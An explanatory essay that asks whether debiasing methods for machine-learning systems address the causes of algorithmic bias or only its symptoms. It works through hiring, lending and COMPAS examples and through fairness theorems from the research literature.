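# Does technical debiasing address the causes of bias in AI systems or only the symptoms?

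## What counts as a cause of bias, and what counts as a symptom?

Algorithmic bias is a pattern in which a computer system treats some groups worse than others without good reason. Researchers have found it in software that ranks job applicants, scores borrowers and recognises faces. Simon, Wong and Rieder (2020), in *Algorithmic bias and the Value Sensitive Design approach*, date the start of a long run of such findings to 2016. That year, journalists at ProPublica, an American news organisation, examined COMPAS, a program that helps judges and parole officers estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend. They found it overestimated the risk for black defendants and underestimated it for white ones. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied that the program was about equally accurate whatever the defendant's ethnicity.

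Engineers usually respond to findings like these with debiasing, which means changing a system's data, training or outputs to reduce the disparity (the measured difference between groups). Critics object that debiasing treats symptoms and leaves the cause alone. Whether they are right depends a good deal on which cause they mean.

### A hiring model

Suppose a company wants software to sort applications for a sales job. The training data, the examples from which a program works out a rule, are the company's files on people it hired in earlier years. Each file lists some features (the person's degree, years of experience and interview mark) and a rating that a manager gave after two years.

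The company wants to know who will be a good employee. No file records that, so the company uses whether the manager's rating was at least four out of five. This is the target variable, the quantity the model learns to predict. Each person's recorded value, yes or no, is their label. A target like this is a proxy because it stands in for what the company cares about.

Training finds the combination of features that best matches the labels. The model then gives each new applicant a score between 0 and 1 that estimates their chance of a good rating. The company picks a threshold, say 0.5, and invites everyone above it. In the *Classification* chapter of their textbook *Fairness and Machine Learning*, Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan (2023) point out that a threshold of 0.5 is best only if both kinds of mistake are equally bad. An employer who fears a bad hire more than a missed good one should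 set a higher threshold.

Engineers test the model on people whose labels they know but whose files they kept out of training. Each person falls into one of the four cells of the confusion matrix. Here are invented results for 100 men and 100 women.

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Good rating, model selects (true positive) | 48 | 24 |
| Good rating, model rejects (false negative) | 12 | 16 |
| Poor rating, model selects (false positive) | 12 | 6 |
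| Poor rating, model rejects (true negative) | 28 | 54 |

In these records, 60 per cent of the men and 40 per cent of the women have good ratings. If the ratings are accurate, those figures are the base rates, the shares of each group that truly have the outcome.

### Four ways to measure the gap

Ŷ = 1 means that the model selects a person, Y = 1 means that the person has a good rating, and A is the person's group. P(Ŷ = 1 | A = men) is the share of men whom the model selects.

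Demographic parity requires equal selection rates:

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = men) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = women)

The model selects 60 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women, so it misses parity by 30 percentage points. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, thought parity was a poor definition of fairness for two reasons. An employer could choose carefully among men and carelessly among women, and still satisfy parity by selecting both at the same rate. And a perfect model, one that matched every label in the table, would fail because it would select 60 men and 40 women.

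Their alternative, equal opportunity, looks only at people with the good outcome:

P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, A = men) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, A = women)

Among people with good ratings, the model finds 48 of 60 men (80 per cent) and 24 of 40 women (60 per cent).

The false positive rate, P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0), is the share of people without the outcome whom the model wrongly predicts to have it. It is 30 per cent for men (12 of 40) and 10 per cent for women (6 of 60). A false positive benefits a job applicant, but in criminal justice, where the "positive" prediction is that someone will reoffend, it can cause a person to lose their liberty. This reversal often confuses readers of this literature.

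Equalized odds, the stricter of the two definitions from Hardt and colleagues, demands equal opportunity and equal false positive rates together:

P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, A = men) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, A = women), for y = 0 and y = 1

Now suppose the company lowers the threshold for women, and the new threshold happens to select 80 per cent of women with good ratings and 30 per cent of those without, the same rates as for men. The model then selects 32 women with good ratings and 18 without, 50 in all. Equalized odds holds exactly. Demographic parity still fails, with 60 men selected and 50 women, because the two measures conflict when base rates differ.

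But equal opportunity and equalized odds both treat the label as true. Suppose that 60 of the 100 women do the job well, the same number as among the men, but managers gave 20 of those women poor ratings. If the corrected model selects those 20 at the same 30 per cent rate as other women with poor ratings, it selects 6 of them. In total it selects 38 of the 60 capable women, or 63 per cent, against 80 per cent of capable men. An auditor who relies on the ratings finds no gap. Barocas and colleagues concede in *Classification* that equal error rates on an inadequate target do "no good", and that where people cannot agree on an adequate one, it may be right to stop using this kind of learning for the task.

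### Why the numbers cannot reveal the cause

Hardt and colleagues proved that no test that uses only the outcome, the group and the model's score can expose the cause of bias. All four measures above are tests of this kind. The proof consists of two scenarios about lending.

In the first story, a lender's applicants come from two groups of equal size, coded A = +1 and A = −1, and Y is +1 for people who repay and −1 for people who default. In the group coded +1, 88 per cent repay, compared with 12 per cent in the other. The lender sees a financial record, x, which reflects whether a person will repay, blurred by random noise, and has no other connection with the group. The lender also sees the person's group, or something that reveals it, such as the language they speak at home. The most accurate score is the sum of the two, r = x + A. Two applicants with identical records therefore get different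 scores if they belong to different groups, which most people would call profiling.

In the second story the groups differ in wealth, and wealth alone determines the chance of repayment, so the most accurate score is wealth itself. The lender never looks at an applicant's group.

With suitable numbers, the two stories produce identical statistics. In the first, the odds that a member of group A repays are e^(2A) before the lender sees the record. A record of x multiplies those odds by e^(2x), giving e^(2(x + A)), or e^(2r). Once the score is known, group membership gives no further information about repayment, just as with wealth in the second story. With a threshold of zero, either lender approves about 98 per cent of the people who would repay in one group and 50 per cent in the other.

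Both lenders also make the same correction, subtracting A from the score to reach equalized odds. For the first lender, this removes group membership from the score, and with it the cause of that disparity. For the second, it adds group membership to the score to offset a difference in wealth, which remains. The same adjustment therefore removes a cause in one case and treats a symptom in the other, and nobody can tell from the spreadsheet which case they are in. Adding the features to the spreadsheet does not help much unless somebody knows what they mean and how they came about.

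This seems to me the most useful result in the early literature for the present question.

 It means that anyone who calls a correction a cure, or a cosmetic, owes an account of where the disparity came from.

### Where bias can enter

The oldest such account still in wide use dates from 1996, when Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum sorted bias in computer systems by origin. Simon and colleagues summarise the three kinds. Pre-existing bias comes from institutions, practices and attitudes, such as managers marking women down, and usually exists before anyone builds the system. Technical bias comes from the limits of the tools or from forcing human matters into a rigid format. If the hiring software stores experience as one unbroken run of years, for example, it counts a parent who took leave as a beginner. Emergent bias appears only in use, when knowledge or values change or when the system's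 users differ from those its designers had in mind. For instance, the company might open an office abroad, where the software treats applicants with unfamiliar diplomas as having none.

To repair a biased system, people need to know both the origin of the bias and its location in a chain that runs from society through the choice of problem, the target, the data, training and the decision to the effects of use. *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning* (Suresh and Guttag, 2019) covers most of these links with examples.

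Society comes first because a model can do harm even when its data are accurate. In 2018 women ran 5 per cent of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue. An image search for "CEO" that returned 5 per cent women would match that figure but reinforce a stereotype. Google chose to show more women. The choice of problem comes next. The hiring company asked which applicants would earn good ratings, but it could have asked why women in its sales team earn worse ones.

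When people choose what a model should predict, they substitute something they can count for what they want to know. Police forces and courts use arrests as a stand-in for crime, but officers patrol some neighbourhoods far more heavily, so the same conduct leads to more arrests there. Suresh and Guttag distinguish random recording errors, which average out with enough data, from errors that differ between groups, which more data will not remove.

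Data can also cause bias by underrepresenting some groups. About 45 per cent of the pictures in ImageNet, a widely used image collection, came from the United States, compared with 1 per cent from China and 2.1 per cent from India. Models trained on it did worse on pictures of bridegrooms from Pakistan or India than on pictures of Western bridegrooms. Even a sample that accurately reflects the population can contain too few examples of a small minority.

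Training creates a further problem when engineers fit one model to groups that need different ones. HbA1c, a blood measure that doctors use to diagnose and monitor diabetes, appears to vary in complex ways with ethnicity and sex, so a single model may suit nobody well even if every group supplies equal data. Engineers may also miss such failures if the affected group is a small part of the benchmark they test on. Dark-skinned women made up 7.4 and 4.4 per cent of the images in two common face benchmarks, so a product could fail them badly and still lose very little of its overall score.

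Then someone makes a decision. Courts have used risk scores to help set the length of sentences, although developers built the scores to predict future crime and nobody had tested them for sentencing. Finally, decisions can affect earlier steps in the chain. If a factory watches one group of workers more closely, it will record more of their mistakes, and those records will seem to justify watching them even more closely.

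Debiasing acts at three of these links. In the data, engineers might use reweighting, which gives some examples more weight and others less so that group and label are no longer correlated. In training, they can add a penalty or a constraint to limit the gap between groups as well as the model's errors. At the outputs, they leave the model as it is and change its scores or thresholds, as the company did for women. Changes to the purpose, the target or the set of people who take part come earlier. Value-sensitive design, a method for building the values of affected people into technical choices, belongs mostly with these earlier changes.

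Correcting one stage of an AI system's development may not fix a fault at another. Suresh and Guttag illustrate this with two imaginary colleagues. One has a smile detector that misses women's smiles too often, and she improves it by collecting more pictures of women. The other has a model, trained on human ratings, that scores job candidates and rarely favours women. He follows her example and gathers many more records of women, but sees no change.

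In their notation, s picks the sample from the population, r turns people's real traits into recorded features, and t turns their real merits into recorded labels. Collecting more data changes s, which was where the fault lay in the smile detector. In the candidate model, the fault lay in t, because human raters turned merit into a number and every new record passed through the same raters. The example is a thought experiment, so it doesn't show how often either situation arises, but the logic holds for any correction that leaves t unchanged.

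### Two questions and a test

The claim that debiasing treats symptoms, not causes, can refer to the causes of disparity in the system's behaviour or to the causes of inequality in the world the system operates in. An engineer who replaces biased ratings with better ones may have removed the cause of the disparity but done little about the causes of the inequality.

Pay on Uber, the ride-hailing service, shows how widely the answers can differ. Barocas and colleagues discuss the case in another chapter, *A broader view of discrimination*. In 2018, Cody Cook and colleagues, some of them current or former Uber employees, found that women who drove for Uber earned 7 per cent less per active hour than men. The algorithm that matches drivers with riders did not use gender. The researchers attributed the whole gap to where people drove, their experience and their speed, and saw no discrimination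 in any of these factors.

The textbook accepts those calculations but disputes the conclusion. Women avoided some lucrative areas because those areas were less safe. They also left the platform far more often, so they gained less experience, and the study did not examine whether harassment by riders made them leave. On this reading, an engineer would find no gender rule to remove from the matching algorithm, yet unequal safety outside the software would still produce unequal pay through it. Any claim about a "root cause" therefore needs to specify whether that cause is in the system or in society.

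One way to tell whether a correction treats a cause or a symptom is to ask whether the disparity would return if the correction were removed or the setting changed. If the company stopped using the lower threshold for women, the next round of applicants would be scored as before and the gap would return, so the threshold treated a symptom. That doesn't make it worthless, since in the example it raised the number of women selected from 30 to 50.

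Taking the new pictures out of the smile detector's training data would bring the gap back, but that only undoes the repair. It is more useful to ask whether anything still pushes towards the gap while the pictures are in place. Nothing in the finished detector does, but the engineer's colleagues may go on collecting pictures the way they always have, and then the next product will have the same fault. A change of setting can expose the problem sooner, for example when customers in another country start to use the detector.

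Replacing the managers' ratings would remove one cause of bias from the AI system but might leave a cause in the company. Suppose the company uses sales figures as the labels instead. Prejudiced ratings can no longer distort the labels, but if managers also give women worse sales territories, the sales figures will reintroduce the disparity.

Hardt and colleagues see value in the technical correction itself, because it shifts the burden of poor predictions from disadvantaged groups to the decision-maker, who then has a reason to improve them. Simon and colleagues want designers to counter bias in software, but they also want society to remedy its origins. *A broader view of discrimination* holds that technical fixes are only a small fraction of the interventions needed. Other critics think some systems should not exist, however evenly they treat people.

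## When does correcting the training data remove the cause?

An engineer who blames the training data for a disparity can change how much each record counts, restrict the rules that the model may learn, or collect more records. Whether any of these removes a cause depends on what made the data faulty.

### Reweighting

The usual form of reweighting comes from the computer scientists Faisal Kamiran and Toon Calders, and the city of Amsterdam later tried it on a model that screened welfare applications. Each record gets a weight that depends on the person's group and label:

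w(group, label) = P(group) × P(label) / P(group, label)

The numerator is the share of records that would have both this group and this label if the two were unrelated, and the denominator is the share that actually have both. Suppose a company has files on 100 past employees, 60 from group A and 40 from group B, and 40 of the 100 have good ratings.

| | Records | Weight | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|
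| Group A, good rating | 30 | 0.6 × 0.4 / 0.3 = 0.8 | 24 |
| Group A, poor rating | 30 | 0.6 × 0.6 / 0.3 = 1.2 | 36 |
| Group B, good rating | 10 | 0.4 × 0.4 / 0.1 = 1.6 | 16 |
| Group B, poor rating | 30 | 0.4 × 0.6 / 0.3 = 0.8 | 24 |

Before weighting, 50 per cent of group A and 25 per cent of group B have good ratings. Weighting brings both shares to 40 per cent. During training, a mistake about a well-rated member of group B then counts twice as much as a mistake about a poorly rated one.

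These weights are exactly right for one possible history of the file. Suppose 125 people once worked there and 40 per cent of each group did well, but half of group B's successes and a third of group A's failures were never recorded. The weights then restore the true proportions. If instead group A's records are complete and group B's are missing only successes, the recorded group B successes should have a weight of 3 and all other records a weight of 1, which raises group B's success rate to 50 per cent. If the file is accurate, any weighting distorts it. The formula produces the same four weights in all three cases because it uses only the counts in the file.

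### Training under a constraint

Other methods leave the records alone and change what counts as a good model. Defrance, Buyl and De Bie (2024), in *ABCFair*, a benchmark of ten debiasing methods, describe several that add a penalty for unfairness to the ordinary penalty for errors. In outline, training looks for the model with the smallest value of

error rate + λ × gap between groups

where λ sets the price of a gap. With λ at 0.5, a model with 20 per cent errors and a 20-point gap scores 0.20 + 0.10 = 0.30. A model with 24 per cent errors and a 4-point gap scores 0.26 and wins. A constraint is stricter, since it rules out every model whose gap exceeds some limit. One common algorithm enforces the limit by running ordinary training many times on differently weighted records, so the two approaches are closer relatives than they look.

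The gap can be in selection rates or error rates, and to calculate error rates, the software again has to treat the recorded labels as true.

### Collecting more examples

The best-known evidence for collecting more data comes from face analysis. In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested commercial programs that guess a person's gender from a photograph. Error rates reached 34.7 per cent for darker-skinned women but never exceeded 0.8 per cent for lighter-skinned men. When Buolamwini and Deborah Raji repeated the test for a 2019 paper, Microsoft's error rate for darker-skinned women had fallen from about 21 per cent to under 2, and IBM's from about 35 to about 17. Microsoft credited broader training data, among other changes. Amazon's program, which the first test had not included, had an error rate of about 31 per cent for the same group.

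Gaps between groups persist in newer image models. *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs* (2026) compares debiasing methods on attributes chosen because models' predictions still differ clearly between groups, so its results don't show how large the gaps are in today's commercial face software. The paper also doesn't name a source of bias for each dataset, because most datasets combine several.

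Scarce data may not usually be the main problem. In *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025) deliberately introduced bias into seven datasets, including records of income, credit and reoffending and two sets of medical images. In some runs they removed some or all members of the disadvantaged group from the training data. In others they changed that group's favorable labels to unfavorable ones, or varied how easily a model could guess the group from other features, known as proxies. They then tested the models on unaltered data. Removing people did less harm than they had expected from the literature, and wrong labels combined with strong proxies did far more.

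Their test sets were free of the damage they had added, but not of bias already in the data. The reoffending labels, for instance, still contained any bias introduced by policing. Even so, the result fits the thought experiment about the smile detector and the candidate model, in which adding records could not correct wrong labels.

### A theorem about damaged data

Blum and Stangl (2019) showed in *Recovering from Biased Data* that when the training data is biased, a correction can make a model more accurate for the real population instead of sacrificing accuracy for a smaller gap. Under certain assumptions, the most accurate model that satisfies equal opportunity on the biased data is also the most accurate possible model for the real population.

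In Blum and Stangl's model, the records are sound for an advantaged group A but not for a disadvantaged group B. Even the best available rule for deciding whom to accept in each group makes errors, because the features leave out some relevant information. They assume that the best rule accepts the same share of both groups, that it has the same error rate in both, and that its errors fall at random. It follows that the two groups have equal base rates.

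Group B's data can be damaged in two ways. Successes may be missing from the file, or they may have the wrong label. In each case, every success is equally likely to be affected.

Suppose there are 18 people in group B and the best rule has an error rate of one third. It accepts nine of them, of whom six succeed and three don't. It rejects the other nine, of whom three would have succeeded. Now suppose two thirds of the successes go missing from the training data. Two successes and three failures remain among the nine people the model should accept, and one success and six failures remain among the other nine. A learner that only minimises errors will reject the whole group, because rejecting everyone makes three errors on the remaining records, while the best rule makes four.

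Equal opportunity prevents this, because a model that rejected all of group B would find none of its successes and would therefore have to find none of group A's either. If group A also has 18 people, rejecting everybody makes nine errors in group A and three in group B, 12 in total. The best rule makes six errors in group A and four in group B, 10 in total, so it is more accurate.

The best rule also passes the fairness test on the damaged file. It accepts six of group B's nine successes in the full population and two of the three in the file. The proportion is the same because successes went missing at the same rate whether or not the rule would have accepted them.

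The rescue works as long as group A is large enough and its labels clear enough to make rejecting everybody a bad bargain. For missing successes, the condition is

(1 − r)(1 − 2η) + r((1 − η)β − η) > 0

where r is group B's share of the population, η is the best rule's error rate and β is the share of group B's successes that survive. In the example the left side comes to 1/9. If the groups are equal in size but the error rate is 40 per cent and only a tenth of the successes survive, it comes to −0.07. The constrained learner then rejects everyone in both groups, which is perfectly equal and no use to anyone.

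Blum and Stangl checked whether other remedies repair the same damage. Where the table has a yes, the two constraints work only under a condition like the one above.

| Remedy | Successes missing | Successes mislabelled | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal opportunity constraint | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Equalized odds constraint | Yes | No | No |
| Extra weight on group B's successes | Yes | Yes | No |

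Equalized odds fails on mislabelled data because it also requires equal false positive rates across groups. If managers record one in three of group B's successes as failures, the best rule appears to accept 5 of 12 failures in group B and only 3 of 9 in group A. Two of those five are really successes, but equalized odds counts them as false positives and so excludes the best rule.

The last column includes damage that also removes some of group B's failures from the file, and reweighting can miss this damage entirely. In a hypothetical example, a quarter of each group is capable, which in group B means six of 24 people. Twelve of the other 18 are missing from the file, and managers mislabel three of the six capable people. The file now holds 12 people from group B, three of them with good labels, which is still a quarter. Reweighting changes nothing because this matches group A's rate. A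 model trained on the file can still fail group B, since half of the group's capable people are labeled wrongly.

### How far the theorem stretches

Sharma and Deshpande (2024), in *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?*, found a more general proof. They showed that in Blum and Stangl's setting, the constraint recovers the best rule if and only if the conditions hold. Error rates can also differ between kinds of people, as long as they stay below a fixed limit and the base rates remain equal.

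For arbitrary populations, one version of the result allows the model to abstain on people whose outcome is too uncertain to predict. Under the same conditions, a constrained model trained on damaged data then matches the best abstaining model whenever that model doesn't abstain, provided the best abstaining model satisfies equal opportunity on the undamaged data. Another version doesn't use abstention and requires the best model to be robust, meaning that small distortions of the data wouldn't change which model is best.

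Their results on repeated damage are the most relevant to causes. Suppose the same process damages the data repeatedly, as when each year's hires supply the next year's records. If every round removes some of group B's failures as well as its successes, recovery eventually becomes impossible in their model. A constraint can undo the effect of a biased process on one dataset, but it doesn't stop the process.

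The theorem also assumes unlimited data. Akpinar, Nagireddy and colleagues (2022), in *A Sandbox Tool to Bias(Stress)-Test Fairness Algorithms*, simulated the missing-successes case, with the smaller group at 20 per cent of the population and equalized odds as the constraint. The corrected model agreed with the best rule on about 84 per cent of new, undamaged examples when trained on 300 examples, 94 per cent when trained on 3,000 and 98 per cent when trained on 30,000.

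In the worst cases, correction worked less well than the averages suggest. With 300 examples and nine tenths of the smaller group's successes deleted, agreement within that group was about 64 per cent. With 3,000 examples, an uncorrected model did better than a corrected one whenever a fifth or less of the successes were missing. This was a simple model with seven adjustable numbers, and larger models generally need more data. A small employer with mildly damaged records could easily make its model worse by correcting it.

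### Wrong labels and missing people need different remedies

Favier, Calders and colleagues (2024) ask in *How to be fair?* which remedy suits which kind of bias in the data. They assume that the data are a biased record of a fair world, and they judge a remedy by how accurate the resulting model would be in that world. In one version of the fair world, the groups have equal base rates. Label bias changes some people's labels, and selection bias leaves some people out of the data. Both depend only on a person's group and true label.

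Under label bias, demographic parity is a good target. The mislabelled people are still in the data with their features intact, so the best rule in the running example accepts nine of 18 in group B, as in group A. For wrong labels, this count supports Favier and colleagues over Blum and Stangl, who dismissed demographic parity for both kinds of damage. Sharma and Deshpande's algebra also supports Favier and colleagues, because when nobody is missing, its conditions for demographic parity reduce to those for equal opportunity.

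Selection bias changes who is in the file, so enforcing the same target overcorrects. When two thirds of the successes are missing, the best rule accepts five of the 12 remaining members of group B, or 42 per cent, against 50 per cent of group A. A model that must accept 50 per cent of group B in this file has to include people whom the best rule would reject. When the company uses the model on real applicants, it will accept more than half of group B. Favier and colleagues prove that this happens quite generally, so a measured gap of zero can be a sign that the correction went wrong.

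Reweighting suits selection bias because both multiply the odds for everyone in a group by a fixed number. Wrong labels distort the odds differently. If managers mislabel half of group B's successes, a person who is certain to succeed has a recorded chance of 50 per cent. Tripling the weight on positive labels raises that to 75 per cent, not 100. Blum and Stangl could still count reweighting as a success here because they cared only about whether the final yes-or-no decision was right. The remaining error would matter to a company that ranks people by score.

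Favier and colleagues' experiment on artificial data only partly matched the theory. As predicted, a method that penalises a model when a second network can guess people's groups from the model's predictions did best against label bias and overcorrected under selection bias. But reweighting did worse than expected even on selection bias, which it was expected to handle best. They had no firm explanation, but suspected that the type of model they had trained was responsible.

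### When past discrimination favours the group it harmed

Both theories assume that, among people with the same group and outcome, who is missing from the training data is random. But managers don't choose at random, and this can reverse the expected bias. Rambachan and Roth (2019) call this "bias reversal" in *Bias In, Bias Out?*.

Imagine black and white applicants with identical CVs. Half of each group interview well and go on to succeed 80 per cent of the time. The other half interview badly and succeed 40 per cent of the time. Nobody records the interviews. A prejudiced manager hires all the white applicants but only those black applicants who interviewed well. What a model learns from this depends on what the company trains it to predict. (The figures are invented, but the pattern follows from Rambachan and Roth's theorems.)

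| Prediction for this CV | Black applicants | White applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Success, among people hired | 80% | 60% |
| Being hired | 50% | 100% |
| Hired and successful, with everyone else counted as a failure | 40% | 60% |

In the first row the model favours black applicants, and it favours them more when the manager is more prejudiced. In the other two rows it inherits the manager's prejudice. The choice of target variable (discussed in its own section below) can therefore reverse the direction of the bias.

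Rambachan and Roth tested this on records of New York's stop-and-frisk programme from 2008 to 2013, which include more than 350,000 searches. They hid the officers' stated reasons for each stop from the model and selectively deleted searches to simulate different levels of prejudice. They trained one model to predict who was carrying contraband, using only people who had been searched. As the simulated prejudice against African Americans rose, this model placed fewer of them in the riskier half, while models trained on the other two targets placed more of them there.

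The argument depends on accurate outcome labels and on the decision-maker knowing something useful that the data leave out. If officers plant evidence, or managers mark down the black employees they do hire, the reversal can disappear. When both conditions hold, the standard corrections can backfire. In the hiring example, the true success rate for this CV is 60 per cent in both groups. An engineer who notices how few black employees are in the data and gives their successes more weight raises an estimate that is already too high. That overestimate also comes from the manager's prejudice, and it would fade if the manager became fair.

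### Base rates that nobody can see

Blum and Stangl's theorem assumes that base rates are equal across groups, and so does the argument for demographic parity. Akpinar and colleagues tested what happens when the rates differ. They deleted 40 per cent of the smaller group's successes, trained on 30,000 examples, and varied the difference between the groups' true base rates. The corrected model matched the best rule when the rates were equal, and moved further from it as the difference grew.

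Under selection bias, an engineer cannot check the assumption against the data. Favier and colleagues proved that for any pair of recorded success rates, some pattern of missing records would produce them from equal true rates. In the file of 100 employees, 50 per cent of one group and 25 per cent of the other, group B, have good ratings. A company would have this same file if the ratings were complete and correct, or if the groups were equally able and two thirds of group B's successes had gone missing.

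Wrong labels leave slightly more evidence, because random mislabelling makes outcomes less predictable. In one of Favier and colleagues' invented datasets, every man with a doctorate has a good label and every man with only a bachelor's degree has a bad one, so random mislabelling can't have affected the men, and their true success rate is the recorded 71 per cent. Among the women, 27 per cent have good labels, including two thirds of those with doctorates. If mislabelling had hidden more than a third of the women's successes, fewer women with doctorates would have good labels. The women's true rate is therefore at most about 41 per cent, so the base rates can't be equal. This test can rule out equal base rates but can't confirm them, because a dataset that passes is compatible with many different amounts of mislabelling, each of which calls for a different correction.

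The evidence for equal base rates therefore has to come from outside the training data. Blum and Stangl point to offences for which arrest rates differ widely between groups, although surveys and other research suggest that the groups offend at similar rates. Evidence like this gives the correction a factual basis. An engineer who corrects the data without it is choosing a fairness goal, which may be a good one, but the theorem no longer guarantees a more accurate model.

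### Tests against true labels

Researchers can measure how well a correction works if they know the true labels and hide them during training. Most such tests use artificial data. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) reports one set of tests in which a model trained on biased labels remained well calibrated against those labels, meaning that its scores matched the recorded rates, but the scores diverged from the true rates. None of the corrections in those experiments fully removed historical bias, in which past disadvantage has already changed people's features, such as income or schooling.

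Real records with both true and biased labels are rare. One set contains the exam results of 856 school students. Researchers primed people to underestimate the boys, then showed them the students' details and asked them to guess who would pass. Defrance and colleagues train models on the guesses and score them on the exam results. *ProbLog4Fairness* (Adriaensen, Van Praet and colleagues, 2025) uses the same records to compare standard corrections with a new method. In this method, the engineer specifies how the labels became biased, for example by stating what share of the boys who would pass are marked as failing, and the model learns to predict the unbiased labels.

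Their method predicted the real results better than the standard corrections did, and its predicted gap between boys and girls was close to the true one. It still did worse than a model trained on the real results, probably because the annotators had other biases that nobody had written down. Testing against the annotators' biased guesses made the standard corrections look better than they were. In separate tests on artificial data where the true rates differed between groups, the standard corrections removed the real difference along with the false one.

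Results on images are also mixed. *ProbLog4Fairness* also tests its method on celebrity photographs with corrected labels for whether the mouth is slightly open, where it recovered part of the accuracy that clean labels would have given. *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (2026) compares methods for models that trace the outlines of objects, again with clean outlines held back for scoring. Only one method consistently reduced the true gap on face images at both levels of damage. On a second set of images, the best method depended on the measure of accuracy.

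Adriaensen and colleagues' approach comes closest to removing a cause from the system, because it models the damage to the data. But the engineer has to know how much damage there was, and in the student test the researchers supplied that figure themselves. They don't try to learn it from the biased data, since many combinations of damage and model would fit that data equally well, including biased ones. They recommend estimating it from a small sample of people who have both a biased label and a true one, and in their artificial tests small errors in the estimate did little harm. A school can get such a sample by waiting for the exam, but an employer can get one for rejected applicants only by hiring some of them.

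## What changes when only a model's outputs are adjusted?

Post-processing means changing a model's scores, or the decisions based on them, without retraining the model. For example, a company that buys its hiring software may never see the training data, let alone correct the labels, but it gets a score for each applicant and decides how to use it.

### A threshold for each group

In the hiring example, the company's lower threshold for women happened to match the men's results exactly. Real scores rarely line up so neatly.

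Each threshold produces two rates for a group: the true positive rate (the share of people with the good outcome whom the model selects) and the false positive rate. Lowering the threshold raises both. Plotting these pairs for every threshold gives each group a curve, which Hardt and colleagues use to choose thresholds. For equal opportunity, the company picks a true positive rate and sets each group's threshold to produce that rate. It can try every possible rate and keep the one that costs it least.

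Equalized odds is harder to achieve because the true and false positive rates must both match across groups, and the groups' ROC curves may meet only where the company selects everybody or nobody. Hardt and colleagues solve this by making some decisions at random. Suppose the score is less accurate for women, so that at a 30 per cent false positive rate the company selects 75 per cent of well-rated women and 80 per cent of well-rated men. The company can't raise the women's figure without also selecting more poorly rated women, so it lowers the men's to 75 per cent by deciding some men's outcomes by lottery.

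It does this by setting two thresholds for men. The company invites every man above the higher threshold, which includes 42 of the 60 well-rated men and 8 of the 40 poorly rated men. Another 12 well-rated and 16 poorly rated men fall between the thresholds, and the company invites a random quarter of each group, on average 3 and 4 men. That makes 45 of the 60 well-rated men (75 per cent) and 12 of the 40 poorly rated men (30 per cent), the same rates as for women. The adjustment takes invitations from three well-rated men without giving any more to women.

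Hardt and colleagues estimated what such rules would cost a lender, using 301,536 American credit scores from 2003. They assumed that a loan made money if the borrower had at least an 82 per cent chance of not defaulting on any account.

| Rule | Share of the maximum profit |
|---|---|
| One threshold for all races | 99.3% |
| Equal opportunity | 92.8% |
| Equalized odds | 80.2% |
| Demographic parity | 69.8% |

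Equalized odds cost the lender more than twice as much as equal opportunity because the lender could judge no group more accurately than the one whose repayment the scores predicted worst.

Retraining would not always do better. Hardt and colleagues proved that if a score is already as accurate as possible, thresholds of this kind give the best decisions any method could reach under equalized odds. If the score is poor, the corrected decisions can be poor too, even if they satisfy equalized odds.

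### Relabelling the close calls

Another method changes only the decisions that the model was least sure about. Kamiran, Mansha and colleagues (2018), in *Exploiting reject option in classification for social discrimination control*, assume that a prejudiced manager forms an honest opinion of an applicant's merit, then raises or lowers it a little because of the applicant's group. This changes the decision for applicants near the threshold but not for outstanding or hopeless ones.

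Their remedy applies a different rule to scores within a distance η of 0.5, which means scores from 0.4 to 0.6 if η is 0.1. In that band, members of the deprived group get the favourable decision and everyone else gets the unfavourable one. A woman with a score of 0.42 gets an invitation and a man with 0.58 doesn't, while a woman with 0.39 is still rejected.

If managers subtracted the same amount from every woman, and the model learned to do the same, the right η would roughly reverse the effect, but the prejudice would still be in the score. If the gap has another cause, such as poor data on women, the people the model misjudged may be far from the threshold. Someone also has to specify which group is deprived, and that choice matters a great deal.

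Group thresholds and reject-option relabelling both remain in use. The 2026 review *Trade-offs Between Individual and Group Fairness in Machine Learning* describes them as among the main ways to correct a finished model.

### Why some gap remains

No choice of thresholds can close every gap at once. In the dispute over the COMPAS risk scores, ProPublica compared false positive rates. Northpointe compared positive predictive value (PPV), the share of people with a high-risk label who do reoffend. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed how one constrains the other:

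FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR

Here p is the base rate, the share of the group that reoffends. TPR is the true positive rate, the share of reoffenders who get the high-risk label, and FPR is the false positive rate, the share of non-reoffenders who get it. The equation is only a way of counting people, as an example with two groups of 1,000 shows.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend (p = 50% and 20%) | 500 | 200 |
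| Reoffenders with a high-risk label (TPR = 0.6) | 300 | 120 |
| Everyone with a high-risk label (PPV = 0.8) | 375 | 150 |
| Wrong high-risk labels | 75 | 30 |
| False positive rate | 75/500 = 15% | 30/800 = 3.75% |

The label is equally reliable in both groups and catches the same share of reoffenders. But someone who will not reoffend is four times as likely to get the label in group A as in the other group, entirely because the groups have different base rates.

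A court that wants equal false positive rates must give something up. If it lowers group A's rate to 3.75 per cent and keeps 80 per cent of the high-risk labels correct (a PPV of 0.8), it catches only 75 of that group's 500 reoffenders. If it instead raises group B's rate to 15 per cent and still catches 60 per cent of reoffenders in both groups, half of group B's high-risk labels are wrong.

In the COMPAS data, 51 per cent of black defendants and 39 per cent of white defendants reoffended within two years. If the positive predictive value and true positive rate were the same for both groups, this difference alone would make the false positive rate about 1.6 times as high for black defendants. ProPublica and Northpointe could therefore both be right about the numbers. But the reoffending rates come from official records, which depend partly on whom the police arrest, so this calculation can't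 show how much of the difference in reoffending is real.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan proved a similar result for risk scores in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016). If a given score corresponds to the same reoffending rate in every group, then average scores cannot be equal across groups both for people who reoffend and for people who don't, unless the groups have the same overall reoffending rate or prediction is perfect.

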